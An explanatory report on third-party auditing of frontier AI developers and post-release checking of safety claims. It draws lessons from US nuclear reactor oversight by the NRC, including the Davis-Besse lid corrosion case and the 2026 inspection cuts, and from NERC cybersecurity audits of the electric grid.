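# Mandatory third-party audits of AI developers and the checking of claims after release

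## What an audit of an AI developer checks, and what changes after release

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent outside body systematically examines whether the company's claims about its models are true and whether its practices meet the standards that apply to it. The audits discussed here are of frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these developers by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. Journalists, academics and customers can already test the public versions of the models, but an auditor sees more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which can include internal risk assessments, versions of a model without its safeguards, and notes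 of the meetings where staff approved a release.

Audits of this kind are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found no standardised external audits of frontier developers. Outside assessment has so far depended mostly on voluntary agreements with developers, although Illinois has now enacted an audit requirement. Power companies, aircraft makers and listed corporations have been checked by outsiders for decades, and the people who check them use fairly settled terms. Discussions of AI often use these terms interchangeably, which hides the fact that some checks can establish much less than others.

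### Licence, inspection, certification, evaluation and audit

A licence, such as a driving licence, is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can withdraw it.

A certificate is weaker than a licence. It is an independent body's statement that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard, and buyers decide how much weight to give it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the Energy Star label as an example. Independent certifiers confirm that an appliance meets the programme's requirements, but manufacturers may sell appliances without the label. Sometimes a regulator makes the certificate compulsory, as the US Federal Communications Commission does for radio transmitters, and it then differs little from a licence.

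Inspection means examining the thing itself. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture, for example, check meat and poultry products against labelling and packaging rules. Carnahan and Phelps point out that the result generally covers only the items inspected, or the batch they came from. That limit matters a good deal when a developer revises its product every few weeks.

An evaluation measures how an AI model behaves, typically by putting a set of questions to it and counting answers of a certain kind. Whether the result is good enough for a particular use is a separate judgement, just as a laboratory can measure the pressure at which a water pipe fails without deciding whether the pipe is good enough for a particular street. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations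 that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

An audit uses such measurements, together with records and interviews, to decide whether a statement holds or a requirement has been met. For example, an accountant auditing a company's books compares the cash the company reports with what its bank confirms. Under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two main international standards bodies' vocabulary for this field, someone must set the requirements before the audit starts.

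People who assess AI companies disagree about how far evaluation and audit belong together, though neither side counts a test result alone as an audit. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, separates generating new facts from analysing existing evidence. Tests for dangerous capabilities by the non-profit METR or the UK AI Security Institute generate facts, while METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models analysed evidence. Buck suspects that the two call for different skills and doubts that one organisation needs to do both, whereas Brundage and colleagues include both in a single audit.

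### First, second and third parties

NIST describes the first party as the supplier, the second as the purchaser or user, and the third as an independent body. An AI developer that tests its own model is doing first-party checking, and a hospital that tests the model before buying it is doing second-party checking. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because they act for users.

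First-party checking can be rigorous. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 paper, proposes that developers adopt the internal audit departments that are standard at listed companies and banks. But a first-party result is still a declaration by an interested party. Carnahan and Phelps write that industries generally accept a supplier's own declaration where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. A system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, is largely such a declaration. A wrong claim about biological weapons could do great harm, and penalties and recalls depend on someone noticing the fault in time.

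A check by a hired outsider is not always a third-party check. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. People who audit algorithms for bias have developed a different usage. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of that field, classifies contractors as second parties and only people with no contractual relationship to the company as third parties. The difference has caused disputes. When the hiring-software company pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" by academics, other researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that its employees were among the co-authors.

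The ISO/IEC usage works better for frontier developers. An auditor needs either a legal right of entry or an agreement with the company to see confidential records, so a rule against all contracts would exclude most audits with inside access. It would still allow work like that of the news organisation ProPublica, which examined a criminal risk-scoring system from outside and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The ISO/IEC test does not settle how much influence a client can have over an auditor it does not formally control.

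### Following the rules, and whether the rules are any good

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document on how the company identifies and limits severe risks from its models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review: a compliance review, which checks whether the company does what its framework says, and an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would keep risk low enough. The paper uses "review" rather than "audit" because an audit usually implies a more formal procedure and greater confidence.

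A company can comply with a standard without achieving the standard's aim. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but omits the heating element. It will not make the pot electrically safe, even if the manufacturer complies fully.

There is reason to worry about the safety frameworks against which auditors would check companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and the study acknowledges that low scores may be natural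 in so young a field. A more troubling finding is that most frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions such as pausing development. A compliance reviewer can do little with a promise to consider something, since almost any conduct satisfies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

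### A claim to check

Suppose a developer claims that "the released model gives dangerous help on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests about biological weapons". This claim is invented, but it resembles real ones. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 5 had "maintained high harmless response rates" when testers sent it single harmful requests. The invented claim is useful because it gives a number that someone could show to be wrong.

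Nearly every phrase in the claim needs its own evidence. "Dangerous help" needs a written rule for which answers count, and some evidence that different graders judge the same answer the same way. This rule is hard to write in biology because a good answer for a vaccine laboratory may also be a good answer for an attacker. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent.

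To check a claim about "requests about biological weapons", an auditor needs a list of test requests and an argument that the list resembles what people will actually ask. A true figure can be very misleading if few of the test requests are dangerous. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 test requests seek anything dangerous, and the rest are homework questions on Cold War history and questions about the news. A model that helps with nine of the 50 has given dangerous help on 0.9 requests in 1,000, so the claim holds even though the model helped with nearly a fifth of the dangerous requests. An auditor would want to know what share of the test requests are dangerous, and whether they include the disguised, reworded and drawn-out requests that a determined person would try. Confirming a rate this low also takes thousands of test requests.

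A claim about "the released model" needs evidence that the testers examined what the public uses. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model together with its interface, data connections and safety filters, and notes that one model can underlie many systems with different risks. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable is on general release with extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. An audit that confirmed the claim for Fable would not confirm it for Mythos. The auditor would also want to test a version with no safeguards, to see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

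Test results are only part of the file. Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of information a reviewer can use, and each has a bearing on the claim:

- structural information, such as an organisation chart that shows who may block a release;
- procedural information, such as the internal report that carried the test results to that person;
- operational information, such as interviews in which staff explain whether anyone dropped awkward questions from the test;
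- technical information, such as the code and the monitoring systems themselves.

Who produced the results also matters. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and outside evaluators tested some versions. An outside evaluator named in a system card may have tested the company's conclusion by applying a different method to the same question, or may only have supplied expertise or staff during a busy period. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the second service as less about evaluating safety claims than about extending the developer's own capacity.

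Even complete evidence for the claim would not show that the rate is low enough. If people send a million such requests in a year, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows almost a thousand dangerous answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what someone could do with those answers, which a count does not measure.

### What can change while the name stays the same

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They call one common cause "configuration drift", which happens when the developer changes the parts around the model and the old result no longer describes the product. At least seven things, including the model and its users, can change while the product name stays the same.

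- The weights. A developer can train the model further and put the new version in place of the old one.
- The system instructions, a text that the developer places ahead of each conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a change to that text can move the rate in the claim.
- The input and output filters, often smaller AI models that screen requests and answers. A developer can retrain them or adjust how readily they block.
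- The connected tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. A model that knows too little to help an attacker may find the rest online.
- The routing, which decides which of several models answers a request. The rules can differ between groups of users or times of day.
- The numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a form of compression that engineers call quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run and can alter some of its answers.
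- The users. People learn new ways round the safeguards and share them, and the claim can become false although the developer has touched nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had updated its tests of longer conversations, in evaluating Claude Sonnet 5, to keep pace with changing adversarial behaviour.

A case from the summer of 2026 closely resembles the invented claim. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, and had said in the launch announcement that it would refine the safeguards after release. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported the result. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, used them to produce new training data, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the less capable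 model fell by about 85%.

The product was still called Fable 5, but far more biology questions now reached the stronger model. According to Anthropic, most of them were harmless questions about laboratory results or symptoms. The rate of dangerous help may not have risen, but any measurement made in July was of a filter no longer in use. In its announcement, Anthropic gave a figure for the fall in unnecessary blocking, but said only that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests. Checking the claim about 1 in 1,000 requires a figure for those requests.

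Anthropic did at least announce the change. It also keeps a change log in its system card, *Claude Fable 5*. The log records that the company altered a different safeguard, against using the model for frontier AI development, and rewrote the description to match. But the developer decides what goes in the log. In older industries, outside bodies also check products after release. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the bodies that certify radio devices to obtain samples from suppliers or shops, test them again and report every year. Carnahan and Phelps use the standard term, surveillance, for such repeated checks. Brundage and colleagues want something faster for AI, with audit findings that state the conditions they rest on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They make this part of a proposed scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much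 confidence an audit can support.

### Five questions for any system of checking

Industries have arranged outside checking in very different ways. We can compare these arrangements by asking five questions, each of which also applies to the claim about biological weapons.

1. Who gives permission? In some industries an authority must approve before anything starts. Elsewhere the company goes ahead and answers for it afterwards, which is how most AI models have reached the public.
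2. What evidence must the company produce? It might owe a test result, a written argument for safety, records of its decisions, or access to the system itself.
3. Who chooses and pays the checker? A company that does both has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one, and a checker who hopes to be hired again has a reason to oblige.
4. How does the system handle changes? Engineers speak of change control: rules that sort changes into those the operator may make alone and those that need fresh approval. Someone would have to decide which kind a retrained biology filter is.
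5. What follows a failure? If an auditor finds that the true rate is 1 in 200, the result might be a private letter, a published correction, a fine, or an order to take the model out of service.

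## Nuclear power plants: licences, controlled changes and resident inspectors

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. The NRC reviews a plant's design in advance, sets the rule for which later changes need its approval, and keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. In 2002, workers at an Ohio plant found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of a reactor vessel, damage that the inspectors based there had missed. Since 2025 the NRC has been cutting back its inspections, on the grounds that plants have become much safer.

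### The licence and the safety analysis report

A company can obtain a construction permit first and an operating licence when the plant is nearly finished, or it can apply before construction starts for a combined licence that covers both. Either way, it has to make the case that the plant will be safe.

The applicant makes its safety case in a final safety analysis report, which runs to many volumes. The report describes the plant's safety equipment, what each item must do, and the calculations showing that it will do so. For an emergency pump, for example, the report would give the flow of water the pump must deliver after a pipe breaks and the calculation showing that this flow keeps the fuel cool. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the report. Congress also created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose independent experts advise the commissioners on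 the hazards of a proposed reactor.

The company must keep the report up to date for as long as it holds the licence. Inspectors can therefore compare the plant with a current description and ask the company to explain any difference, such as a valve that doesn't match the one in the report. An AI developer's system card, by contrast, mostly describes a model as it was at release.

A much shorter document, the technical specifications, is part of the licence. It sets limits on how the company may run the plant, such as how many emergency generators must be in working order and how long operators have to repair a broken one before they must shut down the reactor. The company cannot change these limits unless the NRC amends the licence.

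### Deciding which changes need approval

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, governs changes to nuclear plants. Engineers make these changes all the time because parts wear out and suppliers go out of business. The NRC could not review every replacement pump, but if it reviewed no changes at all, the licence would soon no longer match the plant.

The rule, which the government's online code carries as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers any modification that affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how operators control it, or the analysis showing that it works. If the modification requires new technical specifications, the company must apply for a licence amendment. It must also apply if the modification would do any of eight things:

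1. make an accident that the safety analysis report covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
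6. create the possibility of a malfunction whose result the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the report's safety case depends.

The NRC added the words "more than minimal" in a revision published in the Federal Register (1999). Before then, a company needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident could count as one.

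To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a plant has an emergency diesel generator that can supply 4,000 kilowatts. According to the safety analysis report, the equipment that must run after an accident needs 3,600 kilowatts, and the generator must always keep 5% of its capacity, or 200 kilowatts, in reserve. The company wants to add a 150-kilowatt chiller to cool a room full of electronics. It would run off the same safety bus, the conductor through which the generator supplies the emergency equipment.

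The company cannot call this maintenance, because guidance on the rule excludes adding loads to a safety bus. The engineers then check the technical specifications, which require a regular test of the generator at 3,800 kilowatts. The new total load is 3,750 kilowatts, so the test still covers it and the specifications don't need to change.

The engineers then check the change against the eight criteria. It meets the first because a chiller does not make a pipe more likely to break. The second is harder to judge because the reserve falls from 400 kilowatts to 250, but that is still above the required 200, and the engineers can reasonably argue that the generator is hardly more likely to fail. The change meets the third, fourth and seventh if the generator still starts the pumps on time, because the fuel then gets no hotter than before and no more radioactive material escapes. The chiller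 also introduces no new type of accident. The eighth requires the engineers to add up the electrical loads by the method in the report. They may run the calculation on a newer computer if the results stay essentially the same. One reviewer gave the example of a move from a mainframe to a workstation that changed the results by less than 1%.

Whether the sixth criterion applies can depend on how the new equipment is controlled. Plants have duplicate sets of safety equipment so that one can fail without the other. Suppose the company installs a chiller on each of the two safety buses, and both chillers run the same control software. A single bug could make both draw too much current at once and cut off power to both sets of pumps. If the report considers only the loss of one bus at a time, the change makes possible a malfunction with a new result, and the company needs the NRC's approval before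 it installs the chillers. If the chillers had simple mechanical controls, it could probably install them without approval.

The company that wants the change makes the first judgement about whether it needs an amendment, using criteria it did not choose. If it decides that no amendment is needed, it must write down why. It must also keep the record of a change to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first read about a change two years after it was made, although an inspector can ask for the file sooner.

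A company assesses each new change against the plant as earlier changes have left it, including those made since the last update of the report. This is a weakness in the rule, because a series of minimal increases in risk could add up to a larger one without any single change needing approval, and none of the eight criteria applies to the total.

### How the NRC grades a running plant

Once a plant is running, the NRC grades it through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that people saw the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. In the same paper, he argued for the cuts of 2026. The process covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, including the events that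 can start an accident, the systems that respond to one, and protection against sabotage.

Some of the evidence comes from performance indicators, figures that the company collects and reports. One is the number of unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. The NRC colours this indicator white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. The thresholds correspond to stages of regulatory response. The NRC has set no yellow or red threshold for some indicators because it could not tie the figures directly to risk data.

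The rest comes from inspections. When an inspector finds that a company has fallen short, NRC staff first decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, they set the colour by estimating how much the problem raised the core damage frequency, the yearly chance that the reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged.

| Colour of finding | Safety significance | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
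|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The colour of a finding depends on how long the fault lasted as well as how serious it was. Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 6 in 100,000 a year. If the company repairs it after a month, the plant has run a twelfth of that added risk, or 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. If nobody notices for a year, the finding is yellow. These estimates rely on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could lead to an accident, and the model can include only failures that someone has thought of. Core damage is also a poor measure of faults in areas such as emergency planning or security, which the NRC grades by separate rules.

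Every quarter, the NRC uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. A reactor with only green results stays in the first column and receives routine inspections. As a reactor gets other colours, the NRC moves it to the right, adds inspections, brings in more senior officials and expects a deeper investigation of the causes. The company is not allowed to run a reactor in the fifth column.

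In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, judges the process better than its predecessor, partly because it looks at narrower areas more often. But an earlier brief by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) found that nearly 20% of operating reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade in the poorer columns. In the group's view, a good system would detect decline early and correct it quickly. The NRC could evidently identify struggling plants, but extra inspections did not always resolve their problems.

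### The inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC first authorised resident inspectors in 1977. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, it expanded the programme so that at least two inspectors would live near each plant and work only there. It still assumes at least two resident inspectors for every operating plant. People who propose embedding evaluators in AI companies often have these inspectors in mind.

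Federal rules require the company to give the inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend planning meetings and read the company's corrective action programme, the log in which staff record problems and repairs. They need no appointment, which makes it hard for the company to tidy up before they arrive.

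The companies pay for the inspectors indirectly, through licence holders' fees, which fund most of the NRC's budget and include hourly charges for inspection. The NRC employs the inspectors and decides where they work, so a company that dislikes its inspector cannot hire another. This removes much of the inspectors' incentive to please the company, but there is still a risk that they will come to share the views of the plant staff they work alongside. The NRC has traditionally limited that risk by moving inspectors to another site after seven years at most.

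According to the NRC, seven resident inspector offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

Some evidence suggests that inspectors who are on site daily find more than those who visit occasionally. King reviewed ten years of findings under the procedure for checking whether companies identify and fix their own problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 were white, and none of those 12 came from the team that visited every two years. According to King, inspectors are more likely to find significant failings in their daily work and when following up selected problems.

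NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell thought this a poor reason to abolish the team visits. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that the teams were meant to judge whether a company's whole system for catching problems works. Crowell wanted inspectors "not assigned to that site" to make that judgement so that it would be objective. A count of white findings is a strange way to measure such a visit, since a company whose system works should have few of them.

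### Checks by other power companies

Plant operators also check one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has traditionally sent a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who may recognise a badly run control room faster than a government inspector would. INPO grades each plant. It keeps its reports confidential so that staff can speak freely, but chief executives learn how their plants compare.

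Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Operators also have reason to care about each other's standards because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

The public cannot read INPO's reports, however, and INPO cannot withdraw a licence. Crowell calls INPO's work complementary to the NRC's inspections and "not a replacement" for them. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), lists INPO among several contributors to the good record of US plants and describes the operators as fundamentally responsible for their own performance.

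### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, like many others, cools its reactor with water that contains boric acid, because boron helps to control the nuclear reaction. The control rods pass through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Some of the nozzles cracked, and leaking water left acid on the lid. In March 2002, workers repairing the cracks found that the acid had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep into the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

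There had been signs for years. Rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors inside the building, so staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. In 2000 workers photographed rust-red deposits that had run down from the lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of several signs without recognising what they meant. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer and had not treated boric acid corrosion as an urgent danger. An NRC task force likewise concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

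FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, had also given the NRC false information, overstating how thorough its inspections of the lid were. In 2005 the NRC fined it $5.45 million, and the next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements.

The NRC could have found the hole sooner. In 2001, after other plants discovered cracked nozzles, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The agency's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman at the time disputed that.

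Resident inspectors can still be useful. These inspectors had the access they needed and saw part of the evidence, but they had no reason to connect clogged filters with the lid of the reactor, and the company's false reports made the connection harder to see. The NRC's colour ratings did not help, because it rated the damage red only after workers had found it. The NRC also had the power to close the plant, but it did not act quickly while the evidence was uncertain. A shutdown is expensive, and officials will hesitate to order one when they might be wrong about the need for it.

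### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to speed up licensing and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. From July 2025, inspectors generally examined the minimum number of items each procedure allows instead of an average number. The commissioners approved much larger changes on 25 March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the measures together reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. In April the NRC voted to cut the resources for security inspections by about half.

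King argues that plants are now so much safer that they need less inspection, and that cuts would let inspectors concentrate on what matters most. The argument draws on 25 years of data. The yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60%. Since 2020, reactors have had roughly half as many scrams a year as in the process's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. White, yellow and red findings have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before. Over the whole period, routine inspection at a typical site fell only from about 2,165 hours a year to 2,012.

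These figures are impressive, but they come from plants that the NRC was inspecting at the old rate, so they do not show how the plants would have performed with 38% fewer hours. King acknowledges that the trends cannot establish exactly how many hours the NRC needs, and credits some of the improvement to better equipment and maintenance, which would remain if hours were cut. Crowell adds that the comparison of hours is "somewhat misleading", because hours rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling again.

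Crowell still voted for most of the changes, but his main worry was how several of them would work together. The commissioners raised the threshold at which a problem counts as more than minor, so inspectors will now document fewer green findings. Companies must still correct the problems, but some will appear only in their own logs. King's staff had also proposed ending the team visits that examine how companies use those logs. An NRC employee who dissented warned that the two changes together could let small problems grow into serious ones unnoticed. The commissioners kept the visits but scheduled them every three years and cut the team from four inspectors to two. A fall in green findings after 2026 could reflect either safer plants or the higher threshold.

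The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than King had asked. His paper proposed one inspection a year and a reduction from 280 to 175 hours. Crowell accepted that but called an annual visit essential, and wanted no further reduction until the NRC had tested the new arrangement. At the urging of the chairman, Ho Nieh, the commissioners adopted the new inspection but scheduled it every three years. Nieh argued that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures when necessary. King's paper also ended the separate procedure for inspecting plant modifications and moved its contents into others, including the new engineering inspection. It reduced the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse, on the basis of surveys and the industry's performance.

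Some checking will pass from the NRC to the companies. US law requires a mock armed attack on each plant at least every three years, and the NRC now runs the exercise and supplies the attackers. Morgan Lewis reports that after the current three-year cycle the company will run the exercise itself while NRC inspectors observe. The Action Matrix has also become more lenient. Several white results together no longer move a reactor from the second column to the third, and a white finding that the company discovers itself no longer counts towards the reactor's column. The second change has a sensible aim, because a company that expects to be punished for reporting a fault may avoid looking for it.

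The NRC also wants to loosen the rule on changes. In July 2026 it proposed a revision of more than 550 pages to its reactor regulations, which it said could save up to $1.86 billion. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two amendments to 50.59. The first would let companies use numerical estimates of risk to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The engineers with the chiller could then calculate how much the smaller reserve adds to the chance of an accident. This is clearer than arguing about the word "minimal", but it depends on the quality of the risk model. The second would let companies change some calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking the new methods. This would weaken the eighth criterion, which prevents a company from getting a better answer by changing the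 calculation. Supporters can reply that the criterion also discourages companies from adopting more accurate models. The proposal would also let the NRC renew operating licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20.

New reactors will also face a lighter process. In April the NRC gave itself more freedom in how it conducts mandatory licensing hearings (Federal Register, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). A rule from October lets applicants rely on tests of demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety. In November the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel or safety-significant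 questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change.

The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, supports reforms to make the NRC quicker and more consistent but warns against moving too fast and damaging public confidence in its independence. Crowell cites the Three Mile Island accident, whose investigators found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".

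The commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections, to take place 24 months after they begin. Each plant will have one of these inspections only every three years, so about a third of plants may not have had one by the time of the review.

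## The electric grid: cybersecurity audits of power companies

Most companies on the US electric grid register with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit organisation, instead of getting a federal safety licence like the one a reactor needs. They must follow NERC's standards, and auditors later check whether they did. Some of the standards deal with cybersecurity, because an attacker who took over the computers in a control room could black out a large area. One of these, CIP-010, requires companies to record the software and settings on such computers and to look for unapproved changes.

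### How the standards became mandatory

In August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and switched off. They belonged to FirstEnergy, which also ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The company's operators did not realise what was happening because their alarm software had failed. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. NERC already had rules for running the grid, but companies followed them voluntarily. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of them and recommended making the rules compulsory, which Congress did in 2005.

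The law put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between states, in charge of the system. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), FERC certified NERC to write and enforce the standards, and NERC delegates most of the monitoring to six regional bodies, such as the Texas Reliability Entity. In January 2008, FERC approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. FERC can also enforce the standards itself and has led some audits every year since fiscal year 2016.

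FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to deal with a problem, but it cannot write a standard itself. The drafting teams come largely from the power industry, and the industry votes on the text. This process brings in people who know the equipment, but it is slow and gives companies a good deal of influence over the rules auditors will hold them to.

Power companies have less influence over the auditors. A company's location determines which regional body audits it, and electricity users fund the audits through charges, under budgets that FERC approves. NERC reviews a sample of the regional bodies' audits, checking among other things whether someone else could reasonably have reached the same conclusions. When NERC proposed replacing its formal audits of the regional bodies with another programme, FERC refused. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) gave NERC until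 June 2023 to submit finished audit reports on all six regional bodies.

### One audit, from sorting to penalty

A power company classifies its own computer systems before an auditor arrives. The CIP standards apply to a device if its failure or misuse would disturb the grid within 15 minutes. The company uses criteria in the standards to rate each group of these devices as high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines how many requirements apply. Large grid control centres are rated high impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnection (a connected grid) is rated at least medium impact.

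Power companies often make mistakes when rating their own impact on the grid. In 2025 FERC reported that some had left small generators, such as those on local distribution lines, out of their totals. Its auditors found companies operating more than 500 of these, with a combined capacity above the 1,500-megawatt threshold. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account of the next year's audits by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that several generating companies had each rated themselves low impact although one affiliate or contractor controlled all their plants from a single point. Some new generators had not registered, and one company had operated above the threshold for more than a year before it did, whereas a nuclear reactor could not legally have started up unregistered.

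NERC's rules call for companies that operate the transmission network or balance supply and demand to be audited at least every three years. Other companies were traditionally audited about every six years. Under NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)*, the regional bodies now adjust how often and how thoroughly they check each company to the risk it poses, so they may audit the owner of a small wind farm much less often than the operator of a city's grid.

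The regional body announces an audit 270 days in advance and sends a formal notification letter 90 days in advance. MRO, the Midwestern regional body, says in a template letter that the aim is "reasonable assurance" of compliance, which is less than certainty. The company then receives requests for evidence: policies, logs, emails, lists of equipment and lists of people with access.

Auditors cannot read everything, so for some requirements they take samples. Suppose a company made 400 changes to its control systems and failed to approve 20 of them properly. An auditor who picks 30 changes at random has about a one in five chance of picking none of those 20. A clean sample is weak evidence that every change was properly approved, though it would be strong evidence against widespread neglect.

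During the visit, auditors interview managers and the employees who do the work, watch them demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment. This can expose a gap between a good written procedure and what staff actually do.

If the auditors find a possible violation, the regional body decides whether a violation occurred and grades the risk as minimal, moderate or serious. The company has to fix the problem and take steps to prevent a repeat. Most minor cases end there. In more serious cases, the regional body can negotiate a settlement with a penalty, which NERC files with FERC as a notice of penalty. In the first half of 2025, fewer than 10% of the cases processed were moderate or serious, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025). Over five years, companies finished about 80% of completed repairs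 within six months of reporting the problem.

Most cases begin with a report from the company itself. NERC and the regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations across all their standards in the first half of 2025, and companies had found nearly 80% of them through their own checks. NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that a company is good at catching its mistakes.

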